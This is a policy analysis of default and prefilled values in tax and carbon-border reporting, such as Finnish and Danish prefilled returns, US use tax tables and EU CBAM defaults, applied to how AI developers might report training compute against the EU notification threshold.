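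The number of people claiming deductions they had to enter themselves, such as travel to work, fell by more than a quarter. Claims for deductions the authority had filled in, such as mortgage interest, rose by a smaller amount. Taxpayers also reported slightly less of the income that was not prefilled, while prefilled income did not change. The effort model predicts this pattern if dealing with a return takes a large fixed amount of effort.

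Evasion might explain the missing income, but not why people stopped claiming deductions that would have saved them tax, unless many of the earlier claims were false. Kotakorpi and Laamanen think changes in evasion may be part of the explanation but are very unlikely to be all of it. They had no audits to check whether the declarations had become more accurate. Total taxable income and tax paid did not change measurably, so the reform saved work without an obvious loss of revenue. A regulator that looked only at these totals would have missed the changes in what people reported.

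Denmark's reform had a much larger effect on filing. From 2008, charities reported donations to the tax authority, which entered them on donors' returns. Gillitzer and Skov (2018), in *The use of third-party information reporting for tax deductions*, found that the number of deductions doubled while their total value rose by only 15%, because most of the new claims were small. Charities' own records showed no matching jump in donations, so people had already been giving the money without claiming for it. About 153,000 people who had a deduction in 2008 had claimed nothing in either of the previous two years, and some 104,000 of them had one in each of the next three years.

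The authorities had not noticed the missing claims, even though they had audited about 20,000 randomly selected taxpayers just before the reform. Gillitzer and Skov report that 7% of the audited taxpayers who claimed for donations had claimed too much. The auditors did not investigate returns where the donation line was empty, so they had good evidence about the accuracy of filed claims but almost none about missing ones.

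The Danish result is strong evidence that prefilling can get more figures filed, but the authority needed the charities' records to do it, and the missing figures saved people money. A notification about training compute brings duties, so a developer has less reason to welcome the reminder. Lim (2023) finds that prefilling could have a more modest benefit for people in the United States who file no return. Most of them do not appear to be required to file, and an estimated 16% are due a refund.

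Lim also estimated that 80% of the simplest American returns, which cover about 20% of taxpayers, would be prefilled correctly. In 61% of the failures, the wages people had reported did not match their employers' records. Audit data suggest that the employer was right in about half of these cases, so the prefilled wages would probably have been correct and the taxpayer's own figure wrong in roughly 6% of the simplest returns. When a default and a self-calculated figure disagree, the default may therefore be the correct one.

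### Firms with expert staff

There is much less evidence about businesses. Several countries now prefill value-added tax returns from electronic invoices. *Pre-Filled VAT Returns*, a page by the tax software company Sovos, reports that more than 92% of taxpayers in Chile used the tax authority's draft return soon after its introduction in 2017. India's system covers the vast majority of businesses, large and small, according to the tax news site VATupdate.

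Firms are evidently willing to start from an official figure when it comes from detailed records of their own sales and purchases, but we can't tell from uptake figures whether their declarations became more accurate. The accountancy firm EY tells companies that they still have to review the prefilled data, challenge it and reconcile it with their own. Kreiner (2020), in *Lessons about tax evasion and tax avoidance*, drawing on work with the Danish tax agency, describes non-compliance by large firms as difficult to measure statistically, so good evidence may take a long time to emerge. In the UK experiment, self-employed people were about as likely as employees to file correctly, but a self-employed person filling in a four-field form is in a very different position from a company with a tax department.

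Inertia should matter less for large AI developers, which will notice if a default doesn't match their records. If passive acceptance of prefilled figures caused most of the extra under-declaring in the UK experiment, expert filers like these might avoid much of it.

Developers could still use the default deliberately to avoid notifying the Commission. In the earlier example of 10,000 H100 chips running for 25 days, a developer that measured 50% utilisation would have to notify, but it could avoid this by keeping a default of 40%. If the default were 60% and the developer measured 40%, it would have a strong incentive to replace the default with its own figure.

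Errors in a default may therefore not cancel out, even if the default is right on average. Suppose the default is 50% and two developers achieve 40% and 60%. If both want a lower total, the first files its measured value and the second files the default. Their declared figures then average 45%, although the true average is 50%. Developers have a strong incentive to do this only near a threshold.

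With a default, an engineer who would refuse to type a false number might still be comfortable leaving an incorrect official one in place, particularly if the company's lawyers had approved it. This is a guess, because all these experiments tested individuals. The rules could remove some of the ambiguity about whether leaving the default in place is dishonest by allowing it only when the developer has no measured value. The Commission's guidelines already ask for the developer's best judgement, and a company with logs showing 50% could hardly claim that 40% was its best estimate.

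A responsive message could catch the larger errors. The form could divide the declared total by what the chips would have done at full speed, and query any result outside the 20% to 60% range that Erben and colleagues give for language models. For the cluster above, a declaration of 4×10^24 FLOP implies utilisation of 19% and would be queried. A declaration based on 40% utilisation would pass, although it is the one that removes the duty to notify. Catching the error was easier in the UK case, because the message's cut-off of 40,000 lay well between the wrong figure and the right one.

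## Standard tables and presumed amounts: more returns, smaller sums

An authority that knows too little about individual filers to prefill their returns can publish a standard table and let them look up an estimate. Use tax provides the closest test of a table against self-calculation. Most American states charge it on purchases where the seller didn't collect sales tax, typically goods ordered from another state. The buyer has to declare the tax, the state rarely has a record of the purchase, and many buyers don't keep one. Some states let buyers choose between adding up their purchases and using an amount from a table.

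The tables probably bring in more returns. They also affect the amounts reported, because most people who pay use tax in the two states with good data report exactly the figure in the table. Nobody has shown that those amounts are more accurate, since there is no reliable measure of what the filers owed. The regulator has much the same problem when a developer trains a model on its own chips, although the developer has far better records than a shopper.

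### Reading an amount from an income table

A use tax table usually has two columns, with income on the left and the estimated tax on the right. In California's table for 2011, in the California Department of Tax and Fee Administration's *Regulation 1685.5 Calculation of Estimated Use Tax* (2026), the estimate for anyone with an income between $40,000 and $59,999 was $35. This is 0.07% of $50,000, the middle of the band. The same percentage of the filer's actual income would be $28 at the bottom of the band and $42 at the top.

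That error is much smaller than the one caused by assuming that people with the same income buy the same amount from other states. The tables make some allowance for this. A filer who bought nothing can report zero, and in most states anyone who bought an expensive item, usually one costing $1,000 or more, must calculate the tax on it separately.

Manzi (2015), in *Use Tax Collection on Income Tax Returns in Other States*, a policy brief for the Minnesota House of Representatives, compared different states' tables. For someone earning $50,000, Oklahoma's table assumed about $300 of untaxed purchases, while the tables in New Jersey and Maine assumed about $900. Shopping habits are unlikely to have differed that much. The first states to use tables had no record of how they had chosen their percentages, and later states seem to have copied them. Manzi (2007), an earlier edition of the brief,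 found some indication that the original percentages came from old federal tables for estimating a person's ordinary sales tax, which is a different quantity from the tax owed on untaxed purchases.

California does publish its method. The percentage in its table is

r = s × m × t

where s is the share of income that people spend on taxable online and mail-order purchases, m is the share of purchases that come from sellers who don't collect the tax, and t is the average tax rate. The state set m at 0.37 in 2012, 0.23 from 2013 to 2018, 0.10 in 2019, 0.036 in 2020 and 0.03 from 2021. If the other two terms had stayed the same, a filer with an estimate of $37 in 2012 would have had an estimate of $3 nine years later.

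The value fell mainly because more sellers began to collect the tax themselves, particularly after the Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that states could require this. The California Department of Tax and Fee Administration's *Initial Statement of Reasons for the Proposed Amendments* (2024) proposed a further cut, to 0.017. Even a documented table can go out of date, and the value of 0.23 may well have been too high by the end of its six years. A table of typical training compute would also need updating, because developers keep changing their chips and the amount of data they use.

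### States with and without tables

In 2012, 27 states had a line for use tax on their income tax return, and 13 of them also provided a table. Manzi's comparison of the states with and without a table is the main evidence that tables lead more people to report an amount.

| | States with a table | States without a table |
|---|---|---|
| Returns reporting use tax | 2.2% | 1.3% |
| Average tax on those returns | $73 | $91 |
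| Tax per 100 returns of any kind | $161 | $118 |

The last row is the product of the first two. The states with tables received about 36% more use tax per return filed, even though people who reported any tax paid less on average.

A lower average can come from new filers who owe little rather than from people understating their tax. Before 2010, Illinois residents had to declare use tax on a separate form, and about 6,000 returns brought in $5.54 million, or roughly $920 each. In the first year that the income tax return had a line for use tax, more than 200,000 people reported a total of $11.9 million, or less than $60 each. The total more than doubled, but the average fell because most of the new filers owed small amounts. Danish deductions for donations followed the same pattern once the tax authority prefilled them.

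The 2012 gap in average amounts is also due entirely to Connecticut, which had no table. Its average was $876, while the next highest in the country was California's $154. Manzi notes that people with incomes above $1 million paid a significant share of Connecticut's use tax, and that the state had audited returns specifically for use tax in the past. Connecticut accounts for only about 4% of the reporting returns in the group without tables but about 41% of the money. Without it, that group's average falls from $91 to about $57, below the $73 in states with tables, and its yield per 100 returns falls to a little over $70. Manzi says that states with tables also collected less per reporting return in earlier years, so Connecticut may not explain the whole pattern over time.

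The same problem affects Manzi's forecast for Minnesota, which did not yet have a use tax line on its return. The forecast is $3.7 million a year with a table and $3.1 million without one. According to the brief, the calculation excludes Connecticut, but the $3.1 million forecast uses an average of $1,314 in untaxed purchases, which is correct only if Connecticut is included. Excluding Connecticut lowers the average to about $760 and the forecast without a table to about $1.8 million, in which case a table would roughly double Minnesota's revenue.

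There are also reasons to doubt that the tables caused the difference in reporting rates. New York and Illinois supply almost half of the reporting returns in the group with tables, and without those two states the group's rate falls from 2.2% to about 1.6%. California and New Jersey had tables but a rate of 0.7%, while Wisconsin had a rate of 3.1% without one.

States with tables were also more likely to make filers write "zero" or tick a box if they owed nothing (eight of the 13, compared with six of the 14 others). Across all 27 states, the reporting rate was 2.0% with this requirement and 1.7% without it. *Testing the Models of Tax Compliance* (Thimmesch, 2015) describes a stronger version in Michigan, where the state's website warned taxpayers that by entering zero they were certifying that they owed no use tax. Requiring an explicit answer removes the option of saying nothing, and that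 option made under-declaring easier in the experiments with prefilled returns.

Reminding taxpayers about use tax may raise the share who declare it as much as a table does. In Nebraska, which had no table, researchers working with the state sent 1,000 taxpayers postcards about the use tax line. Thimmesch reports that 1.6% of them declared use tax, compared with 0.7% of those who received no postcard. States with and without tables differ by the same 0.9 percentage points. Anderson, in *Paying the State Use Tax*, also found that the postcards nearly doubled the revenue, but the recipients were not a representative sample.

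Adding a line for use tax to the return has a large effect even without a table. Louisiana, which had no table, collected about $20,000 a year from individuals before it added the line and more than $500,000 in the first year afterwards. Howard, Seay and Seay (2019) tested this with real payments in *Experimental Evidence on the Efficacy of Current Approaches to Increase Use Tax Compliance* and found that people were significantly more likely to pay when the return had a separate line. Giving people detailed information about their own purchases also helped. Adding a field for training compute to the American filings might therefore achieve more than any default figure.

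A table may still help by saving effort. Thimmesch describes an experiment in which Jones and Sejati asked people in Florida and Illinois how likely they were to pay use tax on an online purchase. An option to pay at the checkout raised stated compliance from 21% to 48% in Florida and from 41% to 76% in Illinois. Information about the tax raised it only to 25% in Florida, and in Illinois it fell to 28%. These are only intentions, and people greatly overstated them. About 4.5% of Illinois returns reported use tax after the state added a line for it.

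Across the states with tables, almost 98% of returns still reported nothing. Some of those filers had no untaxed purchases, but Thimmesch describes compliance by individuals as virtually nonexistent. The researchers who studied Illinois thought lack of enforcement was a more plausible cause than lack of knowledge. A table makes the tax easier to declare, but it gives people no new reason to declare it if they expect no consequences for leaving it out.

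### How the size of the estimate changes the answer

*The Impact of Lookup Tables on Use Tax Reporting* describes an experiment that separates the effect of having a table from the effect of the numbers in it, which a comparison between states cannot do. Some participants saw a table with a high estimate of their use tax, some saw one with a low estimate, and the rest had no table.

Participants with a table were significantly less likely to report $0, the most common answer on real returns. They reported the most tax when shown the high estimate, less when they had no table, and the least when shown the low estimate. The researchers explain this as anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first number one considers, which is often zero when there is no table.

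The results for the low table show how filings can rise while tax revenue falls. Suppose ten people each owe $40. Without a table, five report the full amount and five report nothing, so the state collects $200. If a table lists $15 and eight people report that amount, the state gets three more declarations but only $120. If the table lists $60 and eight people report it, the state collects $480, which is more than all ten owe, and none of the declarations is correct. We can therefore learn little about accuracy from an experiment that measures how much tax people report, unless it also compares each report with the amount owed.

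The high estimate had a stronger effect on people who were less sure how much they might owe. A developer is least sure before a training run, when it has to forecast utilisation, so it could easily start its own estimate from a standard value of 40% or 50%.

### When the estimate becomes the target

In Illinois, a majority of those who paid use tax declared exactly the amount in the table, according to the research that Thimmesch reviews. If they had used the table only as a rough guide, their declarations would have been scattered around it. Few of them can have owed exactly that amount. Because the table amount is based on income, which the state already knew, the state learns from these declarations only that people were willing to pay something.

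Maine provides a useful check because it doubled the estimate in its use tax table in 2008, from 0.04% of income to 0.08%. For someone earning $50,000, the amount rose from $20 to $40. Gunter, an analyst at the state's tax agency, reports in the presentation *Who Pays Maine Use Tax?* that more than 85% of people who paid use tax from 2003 to 2007, when the lower rate applied, used the table. In 2008 the share fell to slightly above 75%. Some people evidently noticed the increase and switched to another figure, but most payers used the table at either rate. Table users' declared tax per dollar of income doubled without any matching change in what they had bought.

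In 2008, 15% of Maine taxpayers who prepared their own return paid use tax, compared with 8% of those who hired a preparer. The gap was slightly wider after Gunter adjusted for income and other differences. Almost half of preparers with 15 to 50 clients had no client who paid use tax, while about one in 18 had a far higher share who paid than their clients' characteristics would predict. Preparers seem to have followed their own habits. Law firms and consultants may likewise make AI developers' declarations more uniform without making them more accurate.

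Italy went further and linked its estimates to the risk of an audit. From the late 1990s until the late 2010s, its tax agency ran sector studies, which used data on similar firms to estimate a small business's revenue from factors such as staff, premises and costs. A firm could run the agency's software before filing, see its presumed revenue, and raise its declared revenue to match. Firms that declared less were more likely to be audited. A firm that had earned more than the presumed amount had little reason to declare the rest.

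Italian firms also supplied the details used in the estimate, so a firm could lower its target by understating them. A table of training compute by cluster size and running time would have the same weakness, because the developer would usually report both.

People sometimes keep a standard amount even when it costs them money. American taxpayers can subtract a fixed sum from their taxable income, called the standard deduction, or itemise, which means listing actual expenses such as mortgage interest and donations. Itemising saves tax when these expenses exceed the standard deduction. Benzarti (2020), in *How Taxing Is Tax Filing?*, found fewer people than expected itemising amounts just above the standard deduction, which suggests that many give up the saving to avoid the paperwork. People with higher incomes gave up more, perhaps because their time is worth more.

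This same fixed burden of dealing with a return appeared to discourage Finnish taxpayers from claiming deductions. Because of it, the number of people who accept a standard amount is a poor measure of how well the amount fits them.

### Maine's bills for blank lines

Until 1999, if a taxpayer left the use tax line blank, Maine assumed they owed a standard share of their income and billed them for it. Manzi gives the share as 4%, which is probably a slip for 0.04%, the rate in the Maine Legislature's *An Act To Make Minor Substantive Changes to the Tax Laws* from 2003. On an income of $50,000, the bill would be $2,000 at 4% and $20 at 0.04%.

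On most returns, a line left blank counts as zero, but in Maine it produced a positive amount, so taxpayers who owed nothing had to say so. Manzi suggests that people used to the bills may have later used the table voluntarily, which would help explain why Maine has had the highest reporting rate in the country (9.4% in 2005 and 10.2% in 2012).

A publicity campaign in the second half of 2006, with television advertisements and letters to taxpayers, may have contributed to the later figure but cannot explain the earlier one. The evidence for the bills' effect is still fairly weak, because it comes from one state and includes no reporting rate from before the bills began. Vermont's rate was 8.3% in 2005, and Manzi mentions no such bills there.

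Thimmesch cites a report that use tax on Maine's income tax returns rose from about $1 million to $3 million a year after the campaign. Maine doubled the amounts in its table in 2008, which probably explains a good part of that increase. About three-quarters of payers used the table, so revenue would have risen substantially even if the campaign had persuaded nobody.

Maine could bill people who left a line blank because their income tax returns showed who they were and how much they earned. If New York added a compute field to its register of large developers, it could see which of them left the field empty, but it would still need some basis for the presumed amount.

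### Protection for filers who use the table

Under California law, if a filer correctly uses the state's table for eligible purchases, the state "may not assess the difference" between the estimate and the tax actually owed. This protection covers personal purchases of items that each cost less than $1,000. Businesses cannot use the table for their purchases.

Suppose someone with a table amount of $35 bought twenty items for $500 each without paying sales tax. At a tax rate of 8%, they would owe $800. California must accept $35, because the limit applies to the price of each item rather than the total. A neighbour who adds up their receipts and overlooks one has no such protection, even though their declaration may be much closer to what they owe.

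Unlike California, Maine treats the estimated payment as provisional. Under the Maine Legislature's *Reporting use tax on individual income tax returns*, taxpayers can choose an estimate, again 0.04% of income, but the state can still review what they owed. If it finds a higher amount, it credits the tax already paid and charges the rest. The same shopper, with an income of $50,000, would pay $20 at first and could later be billed another $780.

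California's guarantee makes the table attractive to people who don't want to keep receipts or worry about an audit, which should encourage them to file. It also gives people who owe more than the estimate a lawful reason not to calculate what they owe. The state has accepted this inaccuracy for small sums that it would hardly ever pursue anyway.

It is hard to say how much inaccuracy California has accepted, because the tax return does not show whether a filer used the table. To estimate how its 2024 proposal would affect revenue, the California Department of Tax and Fee Administration had to assume that all the use tax on income tax returns came from the table. It estimated a loss of up to $2.948 million a year, which it considered probably too high. The European rule that developers must describe how they estimated their compute would avoid this problem if they said which values came from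 a standard source.

A similar guarantee for training compute would be worth far more to the filer. In the earlier example of 10,000 H100 chips, assuming 40% utilisation instead of the real 50% brought the total below 10^25 FLOP. If the Commission promised not to recalculate figures that used a standard value of 40%, the developer could lawfully avoid the duty to notify.

The Commission could limit the guarantee to small cases, as California does, by offering it only when the estimate is far below a threshold. A developer with a standard estimate of 10^24 FLOP would remain under 10^25 even if the true total were five times as high. Maine's rule would be safer for estimates closer to the threshold. The developer could file the standard figure when it planned the run, and the Commission could still hold it to a higher total if the logs later showed one.

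## Who accepts a default and who reports a measured value

Shoppers who owe less than a use tax table's estimate have a reason to work out the real amount, while those who owe more can accept the estimate. Economists call this adverse selection, and it means that a default that is right on average for everyone can be much too low for the people who keep it.

An authority can use adverse selection by raising the default as filers with low figures stop using it, which pushes more of the remaining filers to measure. Europe's carbon border charge works partly this way. A compute threshold removes most of this pressure, because a developer's duties don't increase with its compute figure.

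### Four plants and one average

Suppose four plants make the same product and emit 1, 2, 3 and 4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per unit. The authority charges for emissions but knows only the average, 2.5 tonnes, which it uses as the default. A plant that can prove its own emissions may pay for those instead.

The plants that emit 1 and 2 tonnes prove their figures, because they then pay for less than the default of 2.5 tonnes. The other two emit 3.5 tonnes on average, and the authority raises the default to match. The plant that emits 3 tonnes would now overpay, so it proves its figure too. That leaves only the dirtiest plant, and the default becomes 4 tonnes. The authority has learned what all four plants emit without forcing any of them to report.

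This process works so neatly only if proof is cheap. The table shows where it stops at different costs of proof, each expressed as the amount of emissions a plant could pay for with the same money.

| Cost of proof per unit | Plants that prove their figures | Final default |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 tonnes | 1, 2 and 3 tonnes | 4 tonnes |
| 0.6 tonnes | 1 and 2 tonnes | 3.5 tonnes |
| 1.2 tonnes | 1 tonne | 3 tonnes |
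| 1.6 tonnes | None | 2.5 tonnes |

Suppose proving its emissions costs a plant as much as emitting 0.6 tonnes. The 2-tonne plant at first keeps the default of 2.5, because proof would save it only 0.5 tonnes. Once the cleanest plant stops using the default, the default rises to 3, and the 2-tonne plant can save 1 tonne by proving its emissions. When it does, the default rises to 3.5, which the 3-tonne plant keeps because proof would save it only 0.5 tonnes.

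This happens only if the authority keeps raising the default. If the default stays at 2.5, the two dirtiest plants have no reason to prove their emissions, and the four plants pay for 1 + 2 + 2.5 + 2.5 = 8 tonnes while emitting 10. If the authority instead sets the default to the average of the plants still using it, the total is 10 tonnes wherever the process stops, though the individual figures for those plants may be wrong.

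Cicala, Hémous and Olsen (2022), in *Adverse Selection as a Policy Instrument*, worked out the general version of this scheme. Leaving aside any change in how much a firm produces, their condition for a firm to prove its emissions comes down to

(d − e) × τ × q > F

where d is the default, e is the firm's own emissions per unit, τ is the charge per tonne, q is the number of units and F is the cost of proof. The authority doesn't need to know how emissions vary between firms. It needs only the overall average, from which it can subtract the firms that have proved their figures. If proof costs nothing, every firm ends up revealing its emissions.

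Because the formula includes q, whether a plant proves its figure depends on its size as well as how clean it is. A large plant can spread the cost of proof over more units, so it may prove its figure when an equally clean small plant does not. The filers left on the default are therefore a mix of dirty plants and small ones.

Cicala and colleagues applied their model to methane leaks from oil and gas wells in the Permian Basin, in Texas and New Mexico, where emissions vary greatly from well to well. They estimated that a flat charge on production would cut methane by about 4% and a charge on actual emissions would cut it by 80%, and they expected nearly every operator to prove its emissions under a voluntary scheme. The 80% is an approximation, and an exact calculation in their 2023 slides implies a cut of 54%. These estimates come from simulations in which firms always follow their financial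 interest, and real filers may react more slowly.

### Three years of carbon reports

The closest real-world test is the European Union's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM), which makes importers pay for the greenhouse gases that foreign producers emitted in making steel, aluminium, cement and a few other goods. It is meant to stop production from moving to countries with weaker climate rules. Importers only had to report these emissions from October 2023 to the end of 2025, but they have owed money on new imports since January 2026.

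Importers could use default values without limit in their first three quarterly reports, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes default values for determining embedded emissions* (2023). WTO Center's *What are the default values?* explains that from July 2024, estimates could make up no more than 20% of the emissions of complex goods (goods made from other goods that the charge covers).

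*For a systematic use of default value in the CBAM* (2024), by the climate think tank Sandbag, reports that only 5% of importers chose actual data while defaults were freely available, and that about half still claimed to use defaults after the 20% cap. The paper's text dates the cap to the third quarter of 2023, but its chart shows the change in 2024, which matches the rules.

The European Commission's report *on the application of the Regulation on the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism* (2025) gives similar figures. The share with actual values was 8% to 11% in the first three quarters, jumped to 46% when the cap began, and reached 53% by the second quarter of 2025. The report sometimes describes these figures as shares of importers and sometimes as shares of imports, which can differ when a few companies import most of the goods.

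The Commission's remaining category combines default values with an option called "actual values not available", for importers who could show that they had tried to get the data and failed. Sandbag's half may well include these importers, so it doesn't follow that half of all importers ignored the cap.

For consignments of more than 1,000 tonnes, the share with actual values rose from 25–31% to 90–93%. Importers could evidently get measured values, since nearly all of them did once they had to, but about seven in ten of these consignments had a default while defaults were freely allowed. This suggests that AI companies able to measure may also take a default if nobody objects. The comparison is imperfect because importers had to get their data from foreign suppliers and may have needed the first months to arrange it, whereas an AI developer holds its own logs.

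The reporting period did not test the selection argument, because nobody was paying for emissions. A clean plant saved no money by proving that it was clean, and most importers avoided the work. The jump in 2024 followed a change in the rules, while emissions still had no price.

Reporting more measured values also doesn't necessarily make the figures more accurate. The Commission described proper verification as the next stage. Its preliminary analysis suggested that the number of outliers might have fallen by more than half between late 2023 and mid-2025. That is encouraging but fairly weak evidence of better accuracy, since wrong figures aren't always outliers.

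### Why the defaults carry a mark-up

The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) estimates that administration costs a small importer €5,440 to €6,900 a year with default values and €30,800 to €45,300 with actual values. The EU has since exempted anyone importing less than 50 tonnes a year, which removed about 90% of importers from the system but only about 1% of the emissions.

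For the remaining importers, the default is normally an average for the exporting country plus a mark-up. The exporters' guide *Navigating the European Union's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism* (Riddell and Bonnet, 2026) gives the mark-up as 10% in 2026, 20% in 2027 and 30% from 2028, except for fertilisers, where it stays at 1%.

The official reasons for the mark-up are in the regulation's preamble, which Europalov's *EUs karbongrensejusteringsmekanisme* (2025), a Norwegian page on EU law, reproduces. A default set at the average is too low for any plant that emits more, and the charge would fail in its purpose if importers could pay on a default below their goods' actual emissions. The Commission lacked good enough data on individual foreign plants, so it based the mark-up on how far European plants differ from the European average. It phased in the mark-up to avoid a sudden effect on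 prices and because there might be too few accredited verifiers at first. S&P Global reports that the original plan was a 30% mark-up from the start.

The mark-up also pushes importers to measure, which the trade press treats as its main function. EUROMETAL's *EU Commission looks to update methodology for CBAM default values* calls the mark-up "an additional penalty" for using defaults instead of actual data.

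In the example of the four plants, a mark-up partly compensates for a default that doesn't rise by itself. Suppose the authority keeps the average at 2.5 tonnes and charges €80 per tonne. With a 10% mark-up, the 3-tonne plant pays €220 per unit on the default and would pay €240 on its real emissions, so it keeps the default. At 20% the two amounts are equal. At 30% the default costs €260, and the plant saves €20 per unit by proving its figure. If proof costs €30,000 a year, it is worthwhile only if the plant sells more than 1,500 units a year. The 4-tonne plant keeps the default at all three mark-ups, because even €260 is less than the €320 it would owe on its real emissions.

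For physical goods, reporting actual data can cost less than using defaults even at quite low volumes. In *A guide to the EU CBAM*, a Sandbag report for Chinese firms, Neder (2026) estimates that defaults may cost less for exporters sending less than 550 tonnes of flat steel a year to Europe in 2026, and that this threshold will fall to 350 tonnes by 2034.

An authority could instead allow a default only when the real value is unavailable, which would stop filers from choosing whichever figure is lower. European law on importers' emissions originally included this condition, but in February 2025 the Commission proposed to drop it. Keeping it would have required the Commission to define when emissions cannot be determined, importers to supply evidence, and officials to judge that evidence. The Commission preferred to let importers choose and to rely on the mark-up for protection. The paperwork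 would be much more manageable for a few dozen AI developers than for thousands of importers.

Even when filers can choose between a default and a measured value, they may claim not to know an inconvenient fact. Defaults vary by country, so a manufacturer that bought its materials from a country with a high default could say it didn't know where they came from. The rules therefore assign the highest default of any country when the origin is unknown. The fallback for modified AI models works similarly, since a firm that doesn't know the original training compute usually faces a stricter limit.

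### Early signs from 2026

There is hardly any evidence yet on how importers respond to the mark-up, because the first declarations with money at stake are not due until 30 September 2027. *EU prepares for stricter carbon checks on imports with new guidance* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that verifiers could get access to the official registry only from September 2026. The Commission also expected importers to need defaults in the first years. A high share of defaults in 2026 would therefore not prove that a 10% mark-up is too small.

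Some evidence on the charge as a whole comes from a study of Indian steel exports cited by the Commission. It found that producers with emissions close to or below the EU average kept up their sales and raised their prices by 2% to 3%, while the prices of high-emission producers fell by around 9%. Buyers seem to have begun distinguishing clean steel from dirty steel before anyone had to pay the charge, and the selection argument depends on buyers making that distinction.

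The default tables had to be corrected. According to the reasons given for a correcting regulation of July 2026, reproduced in Europalov's *EUs karbongrensejusteringsmekanisme* (2026), officials had made transcription mistakes while compiling the tables in a hurry. Some values were wrong and others were missing, so goods from Albania and Zambia, among other countries, fell under a general default that was at least as high as the correct one. The corrections apply retroactively.

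The Commission must also revise the defaults by December 2027, and it plans to use data from the registry. In the scheme of Cicala and colleagues, the default follows the average of the firms that have not proved their emissions, whereas the registry will hold measured values mainly for firms that have. If the cleaner firms are the ones reporting, a simple average of their figures would lower the default when it ought to rise.

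The first revision avoided this. According to EUROMETAL's *Draft CBAM default values act clarifies revision logic*, the Commission used the 90th percentile of reported values where it had more than 30 data points, the result was higher than the original default, and the country supplied more than 3% of imports.

### True figures for unrepresentative goods

Sandbag instead wants the EU to apply defaults to all goods of a given type from a given country, preferably with the trading partner's consent, rather than let importers choose between defaults and measured values. One reason is that, with a fixed default, importers will use it for their dirtiest goods and actual data for their cleanest, so total declared emissions will be too low. The other reason is harder to answer because it applies even when every declared figure is true.

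An exporter can choose which goods to send to Europe. Steel made from recycled scrap causes far lower emissions than steel made from ore. A steelmaker can put more scrap into the products it sells to Europe and less into those it sells elsewhere, then declare a low, accurate figure for the European goods without reducing its total emissions. A larger mark-up on default values makes this more profitable.

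Neder estimates that if Chinese goods had the national average emissions, the yearly charge on them would be about €1.385 billion once the system is fully in force in 2034. If China reserved its cleanest products for Europe, the charge would be €303 million, or 78% less. China would need to redirect little of its production to do this, since the exports covered by the charge are only 0.8% of its flat steel output. One low-carbon plant with a capacity of a million tonnes, blending its output with 50% scrap, could supply almost all of them. Some of the saving could come from new clean production, which the charge is meant to encourage, but nobody can tell from a declaration about a single shipment whether that has happened.

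Cicala and colleagues found the same problem when they modelled steel trade between Brazil and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. They compared different policies with an ideal one that taxes all emissions at their full social cost. A uniform border charge achieved 58.9% of the ideal policy's benefits, while letting clean firms prove their emissions achieved slightly less, 58.4%, because dirtier producers expanded to serve the untaxed Brazilian market. Adding a certification fee, which kept some firms from opting in, raised the figure to 71.5%. Henriet (2023), commenting on the paper, describes a similar case in which other states can sell their carbon-free electricity to California and use the rest themselves.

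So Sandbag is right that collecting more measured values doesn't always make a policy work better. But its remedy would give a small plant almost no financial reason to cut emissions. If a plant that makes 1% of a country's steel halves its emissions from an average level, the national default falls by only 0.5%, and its competitors get the same reduction. Sandbag replies that governments would have a reason to clean up the whole industry, which is plausible for a government that cares a great deal about exports to Europe.

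National defaults also allow a different kind of avoidance, in which firms move a stage of production to a country with a lower default. According to EY (2025), the Commission's December 2025 proposals include measures against supply chains redesigned for this purpose. The proposals would also apply the charge to manufacturing scrap, which would close part of the loophole while keeping measured values.

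An AI developer could also be selective, releasing a model trained with just under 10^25 FLOP in Europe and a larger one in other markets. Its figure for the European model would still be true. This selectivity matters less for AI than for carbon, because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever a plant emits it, while the European duties apply to models on the European market. Making the developer use a default would make the information about the European model less accurate.

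### When duties begin all at once

Suppose four developers have trained models with 6×10^24, 9×10^24, 1.2×10^25 and 3×10^25 FLOP, two on each side of the European threshold, and the Commission offers a default estimate to any developer that wants one.

If the default is 8×10^24, all four developers can accept it and none has to notify. The two larger ones escape their duties. The two smaller ones would gain nothing by proving that their totals are below the threshold, because the default already puts them there. With the carbon charge, the cleanest plants are the first to report measured values, which drives up the default for everyone else. That process never starts here because all four developers keep the default. The Commission would also struggle to notice the problem from the average, since it has no independent total for training compute from which to subtract the declared figures.

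If the default is 1.5×10^25, the developers with 6×10^24 and 9×10^24 will replace it with their own figures. That is useful, but the other two have no reason to do the same, even if the Commission raises the default to 2.1×10^25, the average of their actual figures. Both already have to notify, and the developer with 1.2×10^25 gains nothing by proving that its model is smaller than the default. The Commission would know which two models are over the threshold but not that one took two and a half times as much compute as the other.

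A default above the threshold will also fail to catch developers that are willing to understate their compute. An importer that understates its emissions by a tenth saves about a tenth of the charge on them, but a developer gains only if its declared figure falls below the threshold of 10^25 FLOP. A developer that used 3×10^25 FLOP would have to hide two-thirds of its compute, which its records would flatly contradict. One that used 1.2×10^25 would have to hide only 17%. If it declared 9.5×10^24, the true total would even be within the Commission's 30% margin, although the declared figure would not be the developer's best estimate.

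Under the carbon charge, an importer can replace the default only with a value that an accredited verifier has checked. Without a similar check on reported training compute, the figures just below a compute threshold would include both accurate totals and understatements of larger ones.

A mark-up on a default works differently for compute than for carbon. Importers pay per tonne of carbon, so each extra percentage point costs every user of the default a little more and gives a few more of them a reason to measure. A mark-up on a compute default changes developers' duties only if it moves the default across the notification threshold. Adding 10% to a default of 8×10^24 FLOP gives 8.8×10^24, and adding 20% gives 9.6×10^24, both below the threshold. Adding 30% gives 1.04×10^25, so every developer that keeps the default has to notify. Raising the mark-up to 50% has no further effect on them.

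A default for utilisation would have a somewhat more gradual effect, because the result also depends on the developer's own chips and running time. In the earlier example of 10,000 H100 chips, a 10% mark-up on a default of 40% gives 44% utilisation and 9.4×10^24 FLOP, still below the threshold, while a 20% mark-up gives 48% and just over 10^25. More generally, a default of 40% puts a run over the threshold if the chips would have performed at least 2.5×10^25 operations at full speed. A 30% mark-up raises the default to 52% and lowers that minimum to about 1.9×10^25, so it changes which side of the threshold a run falls on only for runs between those two sizes.

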